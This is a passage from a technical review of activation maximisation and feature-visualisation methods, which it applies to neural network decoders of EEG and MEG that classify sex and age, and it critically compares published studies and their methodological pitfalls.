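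The network's architecture also contributes to meaningless patterns. Many networks shrink the image by skipping positions (strides) or combining neighbouring ones (pooling). According to *Feature Visualization*, gradients passing back through these layers form checkerboards, and the search then adds fine patterns unrelated to the class. A decoder that skips time points might produce regular ripples in the same way, and a reader could mistake them for a brain rhythm.

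### Random output directions

Szegedy and colleagues also questioned whether single units are special. They took the activations φ(x) of a late layer, chose a random vector v, and looked for the images with the largest v·φ(x). These images had as much in common as those that maximised a single unit. For one random direction, for example, they were digits with a rounded stroke at the top. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer's activations carry meaning as a whole, and that individual units have no special role.

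The search covered only real images that the networks had not trained on, so the result does not show that optimised images would look equally meaningful. *Feature Visualization* found that images optimised for random directions often made sense, but less often than those optimised for single units. For a decoder that outputs an embedding, a sensible-looking optimised input is weak evidence that its output direction is special, because a random direction might give one too.

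### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

The simplest remedies target fine noise directly. One is a penalty on total variation, which in its basic form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 100 pixels, a pattern that alternates between −1 and 1 has a total variation of 99 × 2 = 198. A single jump from −1 to 1 has a total variation of only 2, as does a gradual ramp between the same values. The penalty therefore suppresses noise but allows sharp edges. With squared differences, the jump would add 4 to the penalty and the ramp about 0.04, so the search would soften edges. Both versions discourage fine texture such as fur, even if the network relies on it. The basic version also tends to produce flat patches with clear outlines, which come from the penalty rather than the network.

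Another option is to blur the image a little at each step. *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose strength depends on frequency. Suppose the gradient for one Fourier coefficient X stays at g, and the blur multiplies the coefficient by b. With step size η, each step replaces X with bX + ηg, so X settles at ηg/(1 − b). A low frequency with b = 0.9 ends at 10ηg, and a high frequency with b = 0.1 at about 1.1ηg. The low frequency becomes nine times as strong although the network responds equally to both, so the spectrum of the result mostly reflects the blur.

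A different kind of constraint is to transform the image randomly before each gradient step. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, and before each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The search then maximises the average score over many slightly different versions of the image. For a linear classifier, averaging over shifts is the same as scoring the original image with an average of shifted weights, so weights that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel. The method rules out patterns that raise the score only in one exact position, but it allows fine detail that raises the score in any position.

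It also imposes a tolerance to shifts that the network may not have. This is a small problem for photographs, where an object can be anywhere. In a brain recording, the decoder may use the delay after a stimulus, which shifts in time would blur. Rotation makes no sense for an array of channels and time points.

All these methods act on small neighbourhoods of the image. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image for "bell pepper" may still consist of scattered shiny green pieces, because adding another piece is easier than building a whole pepper. They leave open whether the network learned the shape of the whole pepper or only the pieces.

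### From Fourier coefficients to a fixed spectrum

The Fourier parameterisation of *Feature Visualization* slows the growth of high frequencies but, without a limit on the coefficients, does not rule them out.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that high-frequency patterns still appear in images made with newer networks. They used the Fourier method to make ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to each other. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers had not observed this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the boost for low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

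MACO writes each Fourier coefficient of the image as r·exp(iφ), where the magnitude r determines how much of that frequency the image contains and the phase φ determines where its peaks lie. It fixes every r at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This strict constraint halves the number of variables and makes a penalty weight unnecessary, although the method still needs random crops and added noise.

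To test whether the images showed more than the quirks of one network, Fel and colleagues passed them to six other classifiers. When the images came from a ResNet, VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of those made with MACO and 20% of those made with the Fourier method. In a vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs of the class.

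Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, every image has the energy of an average photograph at every frequency, whether or not the network responds to it. Areas that barely affect the score fill up with irrelevant texture, which Fel and colleagues hide with a mask computed from the gradients. The method also cannot reveal that a network prefers an unusual spectrum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from natural spectra to expose a spurious feature.

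This could make the method unusable for brain recordings. If a decoder classified single-channel EEG only by the strength of the alpha rhythm, its output would not depend on the phases, so the search could not increase that output by changing them.

### Generative models as priors

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) restricted the search to images that a second network, the generator G, can produce. G was trained to reconstruct photographs from a code of 4,096 numbers, the activations of a late layer in the classifier CaffeNet. Its training also rewarded images that another network could not distinguish from real ones. The search leaves the generator and the classifier under study unchanged and adjusts the code z to maximise f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, where f is the classifier's chosen output. Each number in the code is kept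 within a range typical of photographs.

The results looked almost real, so the researchers tested how much the generator had contributed. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. For one classifier they cut the altered images into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The same generator, trained only on normal photographs, produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, while many of its images for the ordinary classes looked normal.

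This is good evidence that the generator can depart from ordinary photographs when doing so raises the classifier's score. But the generator may still add details that do not affect the score. The researchers suggest that if an optimised picture of a lawn mower contains grass, the network has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may have difficulty drawing a lawn mower without grass. Similarly, the pattern Σw of a linear decoder can be large on a channel whose weight is zero if that channel correlates with others the decoder uses.

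The method's other weaknesses make it hard to tell the two contributions apart. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its target. The images also got worse as the network under study differed more from CaffeNet, so a poor image may result from a mismatch with the generator.

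Different starting points tended to give the same composition, close to the few photographs that activated the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted more variety, and recast the search as drawing samples from p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is the probability of an image and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for class y. Each step is then

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(y|x) + noise

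The weight ε₁ determines how strongly the search moves towards typical images, and ε₂ how strongly it moves towards the class. When ε₁ is zero, the search finds fooling images. Using an L2 penalty amounts to assuming that images follow a normal distribution. Nguyen and colleagues replaced this assumption with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise. If D(x) is its output and the noise has a small variance σ², then ∇log p(x) is approximately (D(x) − x)/σ².

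This described real images poorly when applied to pixels, so they applied it to the generator's code instead. Their final version, which combined the generator and the autoencoder, produced images about as diverse as random photographs of the class. They chose ε₁ and ε₂ separately because this worked better, and in one version ε₁ was 100,000 times smaller than ε₂. The balance between prior and classifier is therefore tuned rather than derived from the probabilities.

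### Training the classifier to resist small changes

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, left the search alone and changed the classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L on the training examples. Robust training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each example:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

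For each example x with label y, an inner search finds the change δ, of length at most ε, that most increases the classifier's loss. An outer step then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed example. After this training, gradient ascent produced recognisable features without a penalty or random shifts. For a given unit, the search produced the same feature whether it started from noise or from various photographs, and that feature was also visible in the test images that activated the unit most. In an ordinary network, the result often still looked like the starting point.

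Since nothing constrains this search, the features must come from the network. But robust training produces a different network, usually a slightly less accurate one, so its images may not reflect the ordinary classifier the researcher wanted to understand. Engstrom and colleagues call robust training a human prior, because they selected changes that people would ignore.

In a linear decoder, an input change of length ε alters the output by at most ε‖w‖, so robust training favours short weight vectors. The penalty on w₁² + w₂² in the earlier example did much the same, and it reduced the influence of the reference channel but left some interference in the output. A robust decoder may therefore give cleaner optimised inputs partly because it has become worse at cancelling noise. For EEG, researchers would also have to decide which changes a decoder should ignore, and human perception offers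 little guidance.

### Does the prior reveal the feature or draw the picture?

Olah and colleagues hold that a constraint reveals what is already there. They report that an unconstrained search, if run for long enough, usually produces an image that shows some of what the unit really detects, although high-frequency patterns dominate it. They regard this as a kind of cheating, because the patterns activate the unit in ways that do not occur in real life. The experiment with shuffled and blurred classes supports their view, because a prior that produced images regardless of what the unit detects would have produced normal ones.

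Engstrom and colleagues reply that once the search includes assumptions about what makes an image look good, it is hard to separate their effect from the network's. They apply this even to random shifts and smoothed gradients. Fel and colleagues agree about generators, but consider a fixed spectrum mild enough to be acceptable. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes optimised images as arbitrary mixtures of different representations, and doubts that human terms can capture what a unit responds to at all. If so, a constraint that makes the image readable would misrepresent the unit.

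Whether removing the noise makes the image less accurate depends on where the noise comes from. Engstrom and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial changes can alter patterns that help to predict the class, although people do not notice them. If the noise consists of such patterns, a smoothness penalty makes the image clearer but removes part of what the network learned from its data. If the noise comes from strides and pooling, removing it loses nothing. We cannot tell which is the case from a single optimised image.

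*Feature Visualization* places visualisation methods on a scale from no constraint, which leads to adversarial examples, to very strong priors, which come close to searching through real photographs. Strong priors therefore bring back the ambiguity of real examples, which optimisation was meant to remove.

### Matching distributions instead of maximising

Two recent methods no longer seek a single maximum. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from a set of reference photographs, such as random members of a class, and adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for the references. It sorts both sets of values and matches them by rank. If a channel has activations of 3, 1 and 2 at three positions and the reference values are 10, 30 and 20, the targets are 30, 10 and 20. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations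 and these targets. An image with ten copies of a dog's face has too many high activations to match the references, so the loss discourages repetition.

Matching would also copy irrelevant features. Photographs of birds often contain grass, which activates many channels even if the unit under study detects only beaks. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. In their comparisons, the images were less repetitive than MACO's and easier to recognise, including for vision transformers. They acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult, perhaps because sorting discards the positions. A more basic limit is that the method relies on the reference photographs, so it can show which of their features the network represents but is unlikely to reveal a response to anything they do not contain.

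Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the feature under study. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, they choose the one closest to p:

minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

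The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when q equals p, and grows as q puts more probability on images that are rare under p. To solve the problem, introduce a multiplier β for the activation constraint and another, ν, for the condition that probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + ν = 0

and therefore

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

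where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies the natural probability of each image by a factor that grows with its activation, and β is just large enough for the average to reach m. An image that never occurs in nature keeps a probability of zero however strongly it activates the feature.

For the linear decoder s(x) = w·x, if p is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, then q is normal with mean βΣw and the same covariance. This mean is proportional to the pattern, and in the two-channel example it is (β, 0). Activation maximisation with a matching penalty returns only the mean, where the interference is zero. Samples from q contain the usual amount of interference, as real recordings would.

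Another way to reach an average activation of m is to collect the real images whose activation exceeds some threshold. The resulting distribution also satisfies the constraint above, so its KL divergence from p is at least as large as the solution's. Many of the selected images also tend to exceed the threshold only slightly. In a two-dimensional simulation with the same average activation for both methods, Zhou and colleagues measured a distance from p of 0.62 for the threshold and 0.51 for their solution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

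For real images, a diffusion model replaces p. Such a model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. Each time, the EnergyDPS method takes the model's prediction of the finished image, computes the feature's activation for that prediction, and nudges the image along the activation's gradient.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features of the image network DINOv3, which they had extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into features of which only a few are active at once). They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations:

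| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and EnergyDPS has only a negligible lead on NRQM. Neither measure depends on the network, and a diffusion model trained on photographs should score well on both whatever the feature is. Four people rated whether a set of images shared a clear concept, but they did not judge whether it was the right one. The activations are more informative because they show that natural-looking images can activate these features about as strongly as MACO's images do. Activation this strong therefore does not require unnatural patterns.

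Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the sceptics. They added a text prompt to EnergyDPS and increased its influence in steps. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the content of the images changed greatly. They present this as a warning against guiding the images with text, but it also means that very different images can activate a feature about equally. The activation alone does not determine the image, so the rest must come from the prior.

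They accept that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural inputs that matter to the network. They also point out that realism does not help when people cannot read the raw data. In seismic imaging, for example, they would apply the prior to a map of underground wave speeds rather than to the recorded waveforms. EEG has the same problem, because even a perfectly realistic trace may mean little to the person looking at it.

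## Sex classification from EEG: one task, different answers

Experts cannot tell from an EEG trace whether it came from a man or a woman, but neural networks can, usually with 80 to 90% accuracy. The task has little practical use, but researchers like it because they know the right answer for every recording and might learn something about the brain from a network that detects a difference people cannot see. *NeuralBench* (2026), a collection of tests for networks that analyse brain recordings, still includes it.

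Researchers disagree about which EEG features the networks use to classify sex. One group reported fast beta activity, another a slower rhythm at 7 to 8 Hz, and a third the distribution of voltages over the scalp, regardless of rhythm. (Delta activity is below about 4 Hz, theta 4 to 8 Hz, alpha 8 to 12 Hz, beta 12 to 25 or 30 Hz and gamma above that, though the boundaries vary between studies.) The groups recorded different people, filtered the signals differently and did not all maximise the same quantity.

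### Beta activity in adults

Van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018) were the first to try deep learning on this task, in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*. They used EEG from 1,308 healthy adults aged 18 to 98, recorded at rest with eyes closed. Their network had six convolutional layers and took in two seconds of signal from 24 channels, or 6,144 values. They averaged its predictions over 40 such windows per person and correctly classified 81% of 308 people it had not trained on. In 100,000 simulations with randomly assigned labels, the best accuracy was 63%.

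They then used gradient ascent to find the window that most activated each filter in every convolutional layer, and computed the spectrum of each result. The inputs for the first two layers looked like white noise, with similar power at all frequencies. From the third layer on, every input had its highest peak in the beta range, and the inputs for the last two layers were also concentrated on some channels. The researchers concluded that fast beta activity, at 20 to 25 Hz, is one of the main differences between the sexes.

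The optimised inputs alone do not support this. A filter can contribute to both the "male" and "female" outputs, so its optimised input shows what it responds to but not which output that favours. If all the deeper filters respond most strongly to beta activity, that may have little to do with sex. Maximising the difference between the two outputs would have addressed the question directly, but the paper only gives results for filters.

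The evidence on sex comes from the researchers' check on real recordings, where women had slightly more power than men at every frequency, with the largest difference in the beta band. A logistic regression that used only the beta power in each channel reached 70% accuracy, so beta power does carry information about sex. But the researchers did not report the same regression for theta or alpha power, so this result does not show that beta is more informative than those bands. The network was 11 percentage points more accurate than the regression, so it also used something other than beta power. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know which properties of the beta rhythm matter.

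The preprocessing makes the upper end of the beta band hard to interpret. Van Putten and colleagues filtered the recordings to between 0.5 and 25 Hz. Their filter was gentle, halving the power at 25 Hz and still letting through up to a fifth of it at 50 Hz, but 20 to 25 Hz was the top of the range that reached the network more or less intact. If the sexes also differ at higher frequencies, the filter would have made that difference harder to detect.

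An optimised input can also exaggerate the frequencies that a filter weakens. In the linear example, a fainter copy of the interference needed a larger weight. EEG is already weaker at higher frequencies, and the filter weakened the upper beta band further, so a network that uses this band has to amplify it strongly. A search without a penalty exaggerates whatever the network amplifies most, and van Putten and colleagues do not describe a penalty.

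### Testing the beta finding in patients with depression

Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Sex From EEG*, looked for the beta difference in 134 patients with major depression, using EEGs recorded before and after four weeks of treatment. They predicted sex using logistic regression on relative beta power (power at 12–25 Hz as a share of power at 0.5–25 Hz). They did not run a neural network, although the paper's subtitle mentions a deep-learning-based classifier.

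Women had more relative beta power than men before and after treatment. Classifying sex by this power, averaged over all electrodes, gave an accuracy of 77% before treatment and 70% after. However, 93 of the 134 patients were women, so labelling every patient a woman would be right 69% of the time. The accuracies are also the best that any permitted threshold achieved on these same patients. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen woman has more relative beta power than a randomly chosen man. It was 0.72 before treatment and 0.74 after, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

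Using all 19 channels separately did not help. When the researchers tested each patient with a model fitted to the other patients, accuracy was 66% before treatment and 69% after, no better than labelling every patient female. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* (Tveter, Tveitstøl and colleagues, 2024) later cited 83.45% for this kind of test, but that figure comes from models fitted to the patients they were tested on.

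A difference in relative power also doesn't show which band differs. Suppose a man and a woman both have 20 units of beta power, but he has 100 units at lower frequencies and she has 80. Her relative beta power is then 20% and his is 17%. Bučková and colleagues also tried absolute beta power, which lowered the accuracy to 68% and 66%. Their study therefore supports a moderate sex difference in the balance between fast and slow activity, which would also be consistent with a network that relied on slow activity.

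In *Dance of the Neurons*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Ghaemi and colleagues tested whether a small network trained on one collection of clinical recordings could classify sex in others. The highest accuracy, 79%, came from training on a large archive from Temple University Hospital and testing on TUAB, a subset of that archive. The paper does not mention removing the shared patients from the training data. Accuracy was lowest for transfer between the Temple collections and NMT, a dataset from a different source.

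### A slower rhythm in children

Truong, Milham and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Applied to Electroencephalography*, tried to rebuild van Putten's network, but the published description omitted some details and was inconsistent on others. For their version, they used recordings from 1,574 participants, half of them female, in the Healthy Brain Network, a public collection covering ages 5 to 22. It reached a per-person accuracy of 85.1%. The same design reached 83.2% when they replaced the raw signal with scalp maps of theta, alpha and beta power. The strength of these three rhythms at each place on the head was therefore enough to achieve most of the accuracy without the waveforms.

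In *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) applied activation maximisation to the raw-signal network. They maximised the logits for "male" and "female" separately, with L1 and total variation penalties, and randomly shifted the input during the search. They ran 20 searches for each sex, each starting from different random noise, and stopped after 400 iterations because further iterations changed little. On average, only the male inputs had a clear peak at 7 to 8 Hz.

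This is better evidence about sex than the filters were, because it compares the two answers directly. The penalties were the same for both, so they cannot have produced the difference on their own. But each search raised a single logit, while the classification depends on the difference between the two logits. The 20 searches also show only how much the result depends on the starting noise, not whether a second network, trained from other random weights, would have the same peak.

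Truong and colleagues also looked at which real recordings activated the outputs most. The window with the highest activation for "female" contained strong drifts, probably from eye movements. The optimised inputs showed no such drifts, perhaps partly because the L1 penalty discourages signals that are far from zero at most time points. The network may therefore have relied on a signal that the optimisation penalised.

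They then added up the activations for each person and compared the 20 highest-ranking people in each category. Correctly classified males and females differed most near 10 Hz. Among misclassified people, the difference was largest at 4 to 8 Hz and at 20 to 23 Hz. Truong and colleagues inferred that alpha activity matters mainly in easy cases and theta activity in difficult ones. But 20 to 23 Hz lies within the band that van Putten and colleagues had named, so the real examples, unlike the optimised inputs, also point to beta activity.

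As a final check, they compared the average spectra of males and females in the validation data and found differences at 5 to 8 Hz and in the alpha band. This confirms that the 7 to 8 Hz peak matches a difference in the recordings. A peak at 10 Hz would have matched the alpha-band difference just as well, so the comparison does not show that the network depends on the slower rhythm more than on others.

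### What the penalties do to raw EEG

For an array x with channels c and time points t, the search maximises

u·f(x) − λ₁ Σ|x(c,t)| − λ₂ TV(x)

where u selects one of the two logits and TV(x) is the total variation. Truong and colleagues chose the settings by trying several and do not report λ₁ or λ₂.

The total variation penalty increases with frequency, but the L1 penalty does not. A sine wave of amplitude a has an average absolute value of 2a/π at any frequency, so the L1 penalty is the same for theta and beta waves of equal amplitude. The wave rises by 2a and falls by 2a in each cycle, so at f cycles per second its total variation is 4af per second. A wave at 22.5 Hz therefore incurs three times the total variation penalty of an equal-amplitude wave at 7.5 Hz, and has to raise the logit correspondingly more to increase the objective.

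This can change the apparent answer even if the network stays the same. Suppose a decoder computes the score

a²/9 + b²

where a is the amplitude of a 7.5 Hz wave and b that of a 22.5 Hz wave. If the usual amplitudes in the recordings are 3 and 1, each wave normally adds 1 to the score, so the decoder relies on both equally. Now limit the input's overall size so that a² + b² ≤ 1. The fast wave alone scores 1 and the slow wave alone scores 1/9, so the search returns pure beta activity. If the limit applies to total variation instead, the slow wave can be three times as large as the fast one. With a = 1 or b = 1/3 the score is 1/9 either way, and the preference for beta has gone. A decoder that relied slightly more on the slow wave would then produce a theta peak.

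Comparing the first layers suggests that the penalties had this kind of effect. First-layer filters cover only about three time points, or 23 milliseconds, which is too short to pick out a particular rhythm. Van Putten and colleagues got white noise for these filters, while Truong and colleagues got spectra that fell smoothly with frequency, like those of real EEG. The networks also differed in their weights and training data, but the smoothness penalty is the most likely cause. A realistic-looking slope in an optimised EEG spectrum is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what EEG looks like.

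Total variation is also awkward across channels, because a penalty that treats the array as an image compares each row with the next, and neighbouring rows need not be neighbouring electrodes. In van Putten and colleagues' list, F8, on the right side of the head, comes just before FC3, which is left of the midline. Smoothing between such rows has no physical justification. The L1 penalty can also select a channel that contains no signal, as it did in the linear example. Random shifts in time do little harm here because the signal in a resting recording is not tied to an event, but a shift along the channel axis would move activity to a different electrode.

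Like the L1 penalty in the linear example, the two penalties together do not reliably limit the input's size, because they grow only in proportion to it.

Some of the inputs for the fourth and fifth layers had unusual activity above 25 Hz. The network would have had little chance to learn about these frequencies, because preprocessing included a very steep filter that removed nearly all of them. Truong and colleagues suggest that the corresponding network filters might use them as a feature or to recognise artefacts, but the response seems more likely to be an accident of training, like the weight on the sensor that always recorded zero.

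### Patterns read directly from the weights

Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, avoided the search altogether by using a very simple network. It has 16 kernels, each a short pattern of 21 channels by 19 time points (76 milliseconds). The network works as follows:

1. It slides each kernel along the recording and, at every position, multiplies the overlapping values and adds them up.
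2. It sets negative sums to zero.
3. It takes the highest sum in each of 40 overlapping stretches of 300 milliseconds, and averages these 40 values.
4. It predicts the sex from the 16 averages by logistic regression.

The sign of a kernel's weight in the last step shows whether a match counts towards "male" or "female". Half of the kernels were male-typical and half were female-typical.

Reading a kernel this way is equivalent to activation maximisation for that kernel alone under an L2 limit, which returns a scaled copy of the weights. The kernels therefore have the same weakness as other filters. Jochmann and colleagues, citing Haufe and colleagues, point out that parts of a kernel may serve to exclude unwanted signals or find the right moment in the recording, and they decline to interpret the waveforms as brain activity.

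Instead, they calculated how much each channel and time point in a real recording contributed to the prediction. They trained the network on clinical recordings from 1,140 patients and tested it on 142 others. When they left artefacts in the data, the contributions clustered around the heartbeats, which the electrodes on the head also pick up. Some of the network's kernels looked like brain rhythms, so someone who had seen only the kernels, or inputs optimised for them, could easily have concluded that the network was using brain activity rather than heartbeats.

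The researchers then removed heart and eye signals with independent component analysis, which splits a recording into separate sources. The contributions were now spread evenly over time, and the accuracy fell only from 78% to 74%, so the heartbeat was a cue but not the only one. They also changed the recordings in other ways, retraining the network each time:

| Recordings | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
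| Uncleaned, 1–40 Hz | 78% |
| Cleaned, 1–40 Hz | 74% |
| Cleaned, delta only (1–4 Hz) | 73% |
| Cleaned, theta only (4–8 Hz) | 73% |
| Cleaned, alpha only (8–14 Hz) | 74% |
| Cleaned, beta only (14–30 Hz) | 71% |
| Cleaned, gamma only (30–40 Hz) | 70% |
| Cleaned, time points in random order | 68% |
| Cleaned, each channel shifted separately in time | 61% |
| Heart signal (ECG) only | 58% |

Shuffling the time points destroys every rhythm but keeps the distribution of voltages over the scalp at each moment. Shifting each channel separately, by up to 200 milliseconds, keeps the rhythms in each channel but disrupts that distribution. The network could still detect sex after the shuffling, but after the shifting it was not significantly better than chance. Jochmann and colleagues concluded that the scalp distribution matters and the rhythms do not. They suspect the cause is partly anatomical,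 since the size and shape of the head affect how signals spread to the electrodes.

That conclusion may hold only for their network and data. Shifting a channel in time hardly changes its power at any frequency, and Truong and colleagues had reached 83% from power maps alone. Jochmann and colleagues note that their network may have been too simple to learn differences in rhythm, and that their patients were in many different states, such as resting, performing tasks or watching flashing lights. With 142 test patients, they could also have missed a small effect.

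Using the heartbeat is fine if the only aim is to predict sex, but it becomes a problem if researchers attribute the result to the brain or want a similar network to diagnose a disease. Many neurological and psychiatric diseases are more common in one sex, so a network trained to detect one of them could improve its score by recognising sex from the heartbeat. Van Putten and colleagues corrected their recordings for eye movements but do not describe removing heartbeats, so their network may have used the heartbeat too.

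### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Age may explain why van Putten's and Truong's groups found different rhythms. Han, Cheung and Chan (2024), in *Aging amplifies sex differences in low alpha and low beta EEG oscillations*, compared relative power in men and women across several public datasets. In their main dataset, men over 30 had more power at 8 to 9 Hz and women over 30 had more at 16 to 20 Hz. They found no significant difference among 125 people aged 20 to 30, or among 71 people aged 18 to 22 from the Healthy Brain Network. Van Putten's group found a beta difference in a sample with an average age of 43, which fits these results well, although they emphasised a somewhat higher band, 20 to 25 Hz.

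The 7 to 8 Hz peak may be the alpha rhythm of children. Tröndle, Popov and colleagues (2022) report in *Decomposing the role of alpha oscillations during brain maturation* that the frequency of this rhythm rises from around 6 Hz in childhood to 10 Hz in adolescence. They also found that girls in the Healthy Brain Network had less alpha power than boys, though a smaller second sample did not show this. If Truong's "theta" peak is alpha, it could be related to the stronger 8 to 9 Hz activity of older men. But the two groups' studies differ in much more than age, and nobody has applied the same search to networks trained on adults and on children.

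The low-pass filters probably don't explain the disagreement, because both groups set the cutoff at 25 Hz. Above that frequency, Truong's filter removed nearly everything and van Putten's weakened the signal, so both groups could easily have missed differences at 30 to 40 Hz, where Jochmann and colleagues still reached 70%. Other preprocessing differences probably explain the drifts in Truong's data. Van Putten and colleagues corrected for eye movements and removed more of the slowest activity, while Truong and colleagues kept every window, including bad ones.

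The effects of the penalties and the choice of layer are harder to separate, since the two groups differed in both. Within each study the layer clearly mattered, as the spectra changed from early to later layers. Such choices can also change the answer in other EEG tasks, even when the data stay the same. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on the same recordings of responses to images and sounds. The networks were about equally accurate, but the time points and electrodes that appeared important depended on the network, the layer and the method. The study used saliency maps and a related technique instead of activation maximisation.

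The best-supported explanation is that many features carry overlapping information about sex. Tveter and colleagues trained networks on 1,780 participants from the Healthy Brain Network and reached an accuracy of about 91%. When they trained one of the networks on a single frequency band at a time, it reached about 90% with every band, including gamma, on at least one of the five groups of test participants. Averaged over all five groups, accuracy differed more between bands and was highest for delta, theta and low beta (12 to 20 Hz), so beta activity is informative even in children. Jochmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in adults, with lower accuracy, and their network was barely more accurate with all the bands than with any single one.

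We would expect such an overlap if anatomy affects all frequencies at once. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood*, which analysed recordings from 6,029 adults, found that women had more power in most bands and suggested that anatomy might be part of the reason. Truong and colleagues mention that girls tend to have thinner skulls than boys of the same age, which lets more of the signal through. A network could use this difference in power at any frequency, and its optimised input might then show the frequency that the network amplifies most or the penalty suppresses least.

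Training a new network on a single band shows what information that band contains, but not which band an existing network uses. To find that out, researchers could remove the 7 to 8 Hz or 20 to 25 Hz activity from real recordings and see how the original network's predictions change. Neither van Putten's group nor Truong's reported doing this.

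## Age from MEG and sleep stage from EEG: optimised inputs read as spectra

Researchers usually compute the spectrum of an optimised brain recording and look for rhythms they already know. *Machine learning for MEG during speech tasks* (Kostas, Pang and Rudzicz, 2019) did this for a network that estimates children's ages. It also tested the trained network on altered recordings, which van Putten and colleagues and Truong and colleagues did not do in their studies of sex classification. *A Novel Activation Maximization-based Approach for Insight into Electrophysiology Classifiers* (Ellis, Sendi and colleagues, 2021) instead optimised the spectrum directly, for sleep staging, where clinical rules already describe what each stage looks like.

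### Telling younger children from older ones

Kostas and colleagues used MEG from 92 people aged 4 to 18, recorded with 151 sensors. On a cue, the participants said "pah", "pah tah kah" or a verb that went with a picture. Each trial ran from 1.5 seconds before the cue to 2 seconds after it, with the signal filtered to 0.5–100 Hz.

The network first uses several nonlinear layers to combine the sensors at each time point into a set of components. It then slides temporal filters along each component, and its last layers turn the results into a prediction. It distinguished children under 10 from people aged 10 or over with 95.1% accuracy on single trials. Classifiers that used precomputed MEG features reached 72.3% at most. However, the researchers tested all five versions of the network on the same nine participants, so the figure depends heavily on those nine. When they retrained the network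 to choose between seven age groups, it was right 28.6% of the time and at most one group off 59.9% of the time.

They ran activation maximisation on the most accurate of the five versions, in two parts. They first searched for the sensor values that most strongly activated each component. Many of the resulting scalp maps had a strong patch over the lower or upper side of the frontal lobe, which includes areas involved in speech. They then skipped the sensors and optimised the signals that enter the temporal filters, once for "under 10" and once for "10 or over".

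The optimised signals are therefore time courses of the network's internal components, and there may be no MEG recording that would produce them. In real data, the components constrain each other because they all come from the same 151 sensors, but the search could change each one separately.

### A realistic start and an L2 penalty

The search began with random noise whose spectrum fell as 1/f, as the spectra of brain recordings roughly do. It maximised

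f(x) − 0.05 Σxᵢ²

for up to 10,000 steps, and stopped early if it made no progress for more than five.

Starting from 1/f noise constrains the result much less than the 1/f scaling of Fourier coefficients that researchers use for images. The starting noise can affect which optimum the search finds, but nothing in the objective favours a 1/f spectrum, and the L2 penalty shrinks any part of the noise that does not help the score. Kostas and colleagues noticed some oddly distributed high-frequency activity in their results and suggested penalising departures from 1/f in future.

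The optimised signals for the younger class had most of their power between about 0 and 14 Hz, and those for the older class between 15 and 22 Hz. The pattern was much the same for all components. The frequency limits are approximate because the spectra had a resolution of only about 3 Hz.

As with the beta rhythm in sex classification, the search can exaggerate fast activity that the network has to amplify. The L2 penalty does not correct for this because it penalises all frequencies equally. The 15–22 Hz activity in the optimised input therefore does not show that this band dominates the recordings of older children, or even the network's decisions about them.

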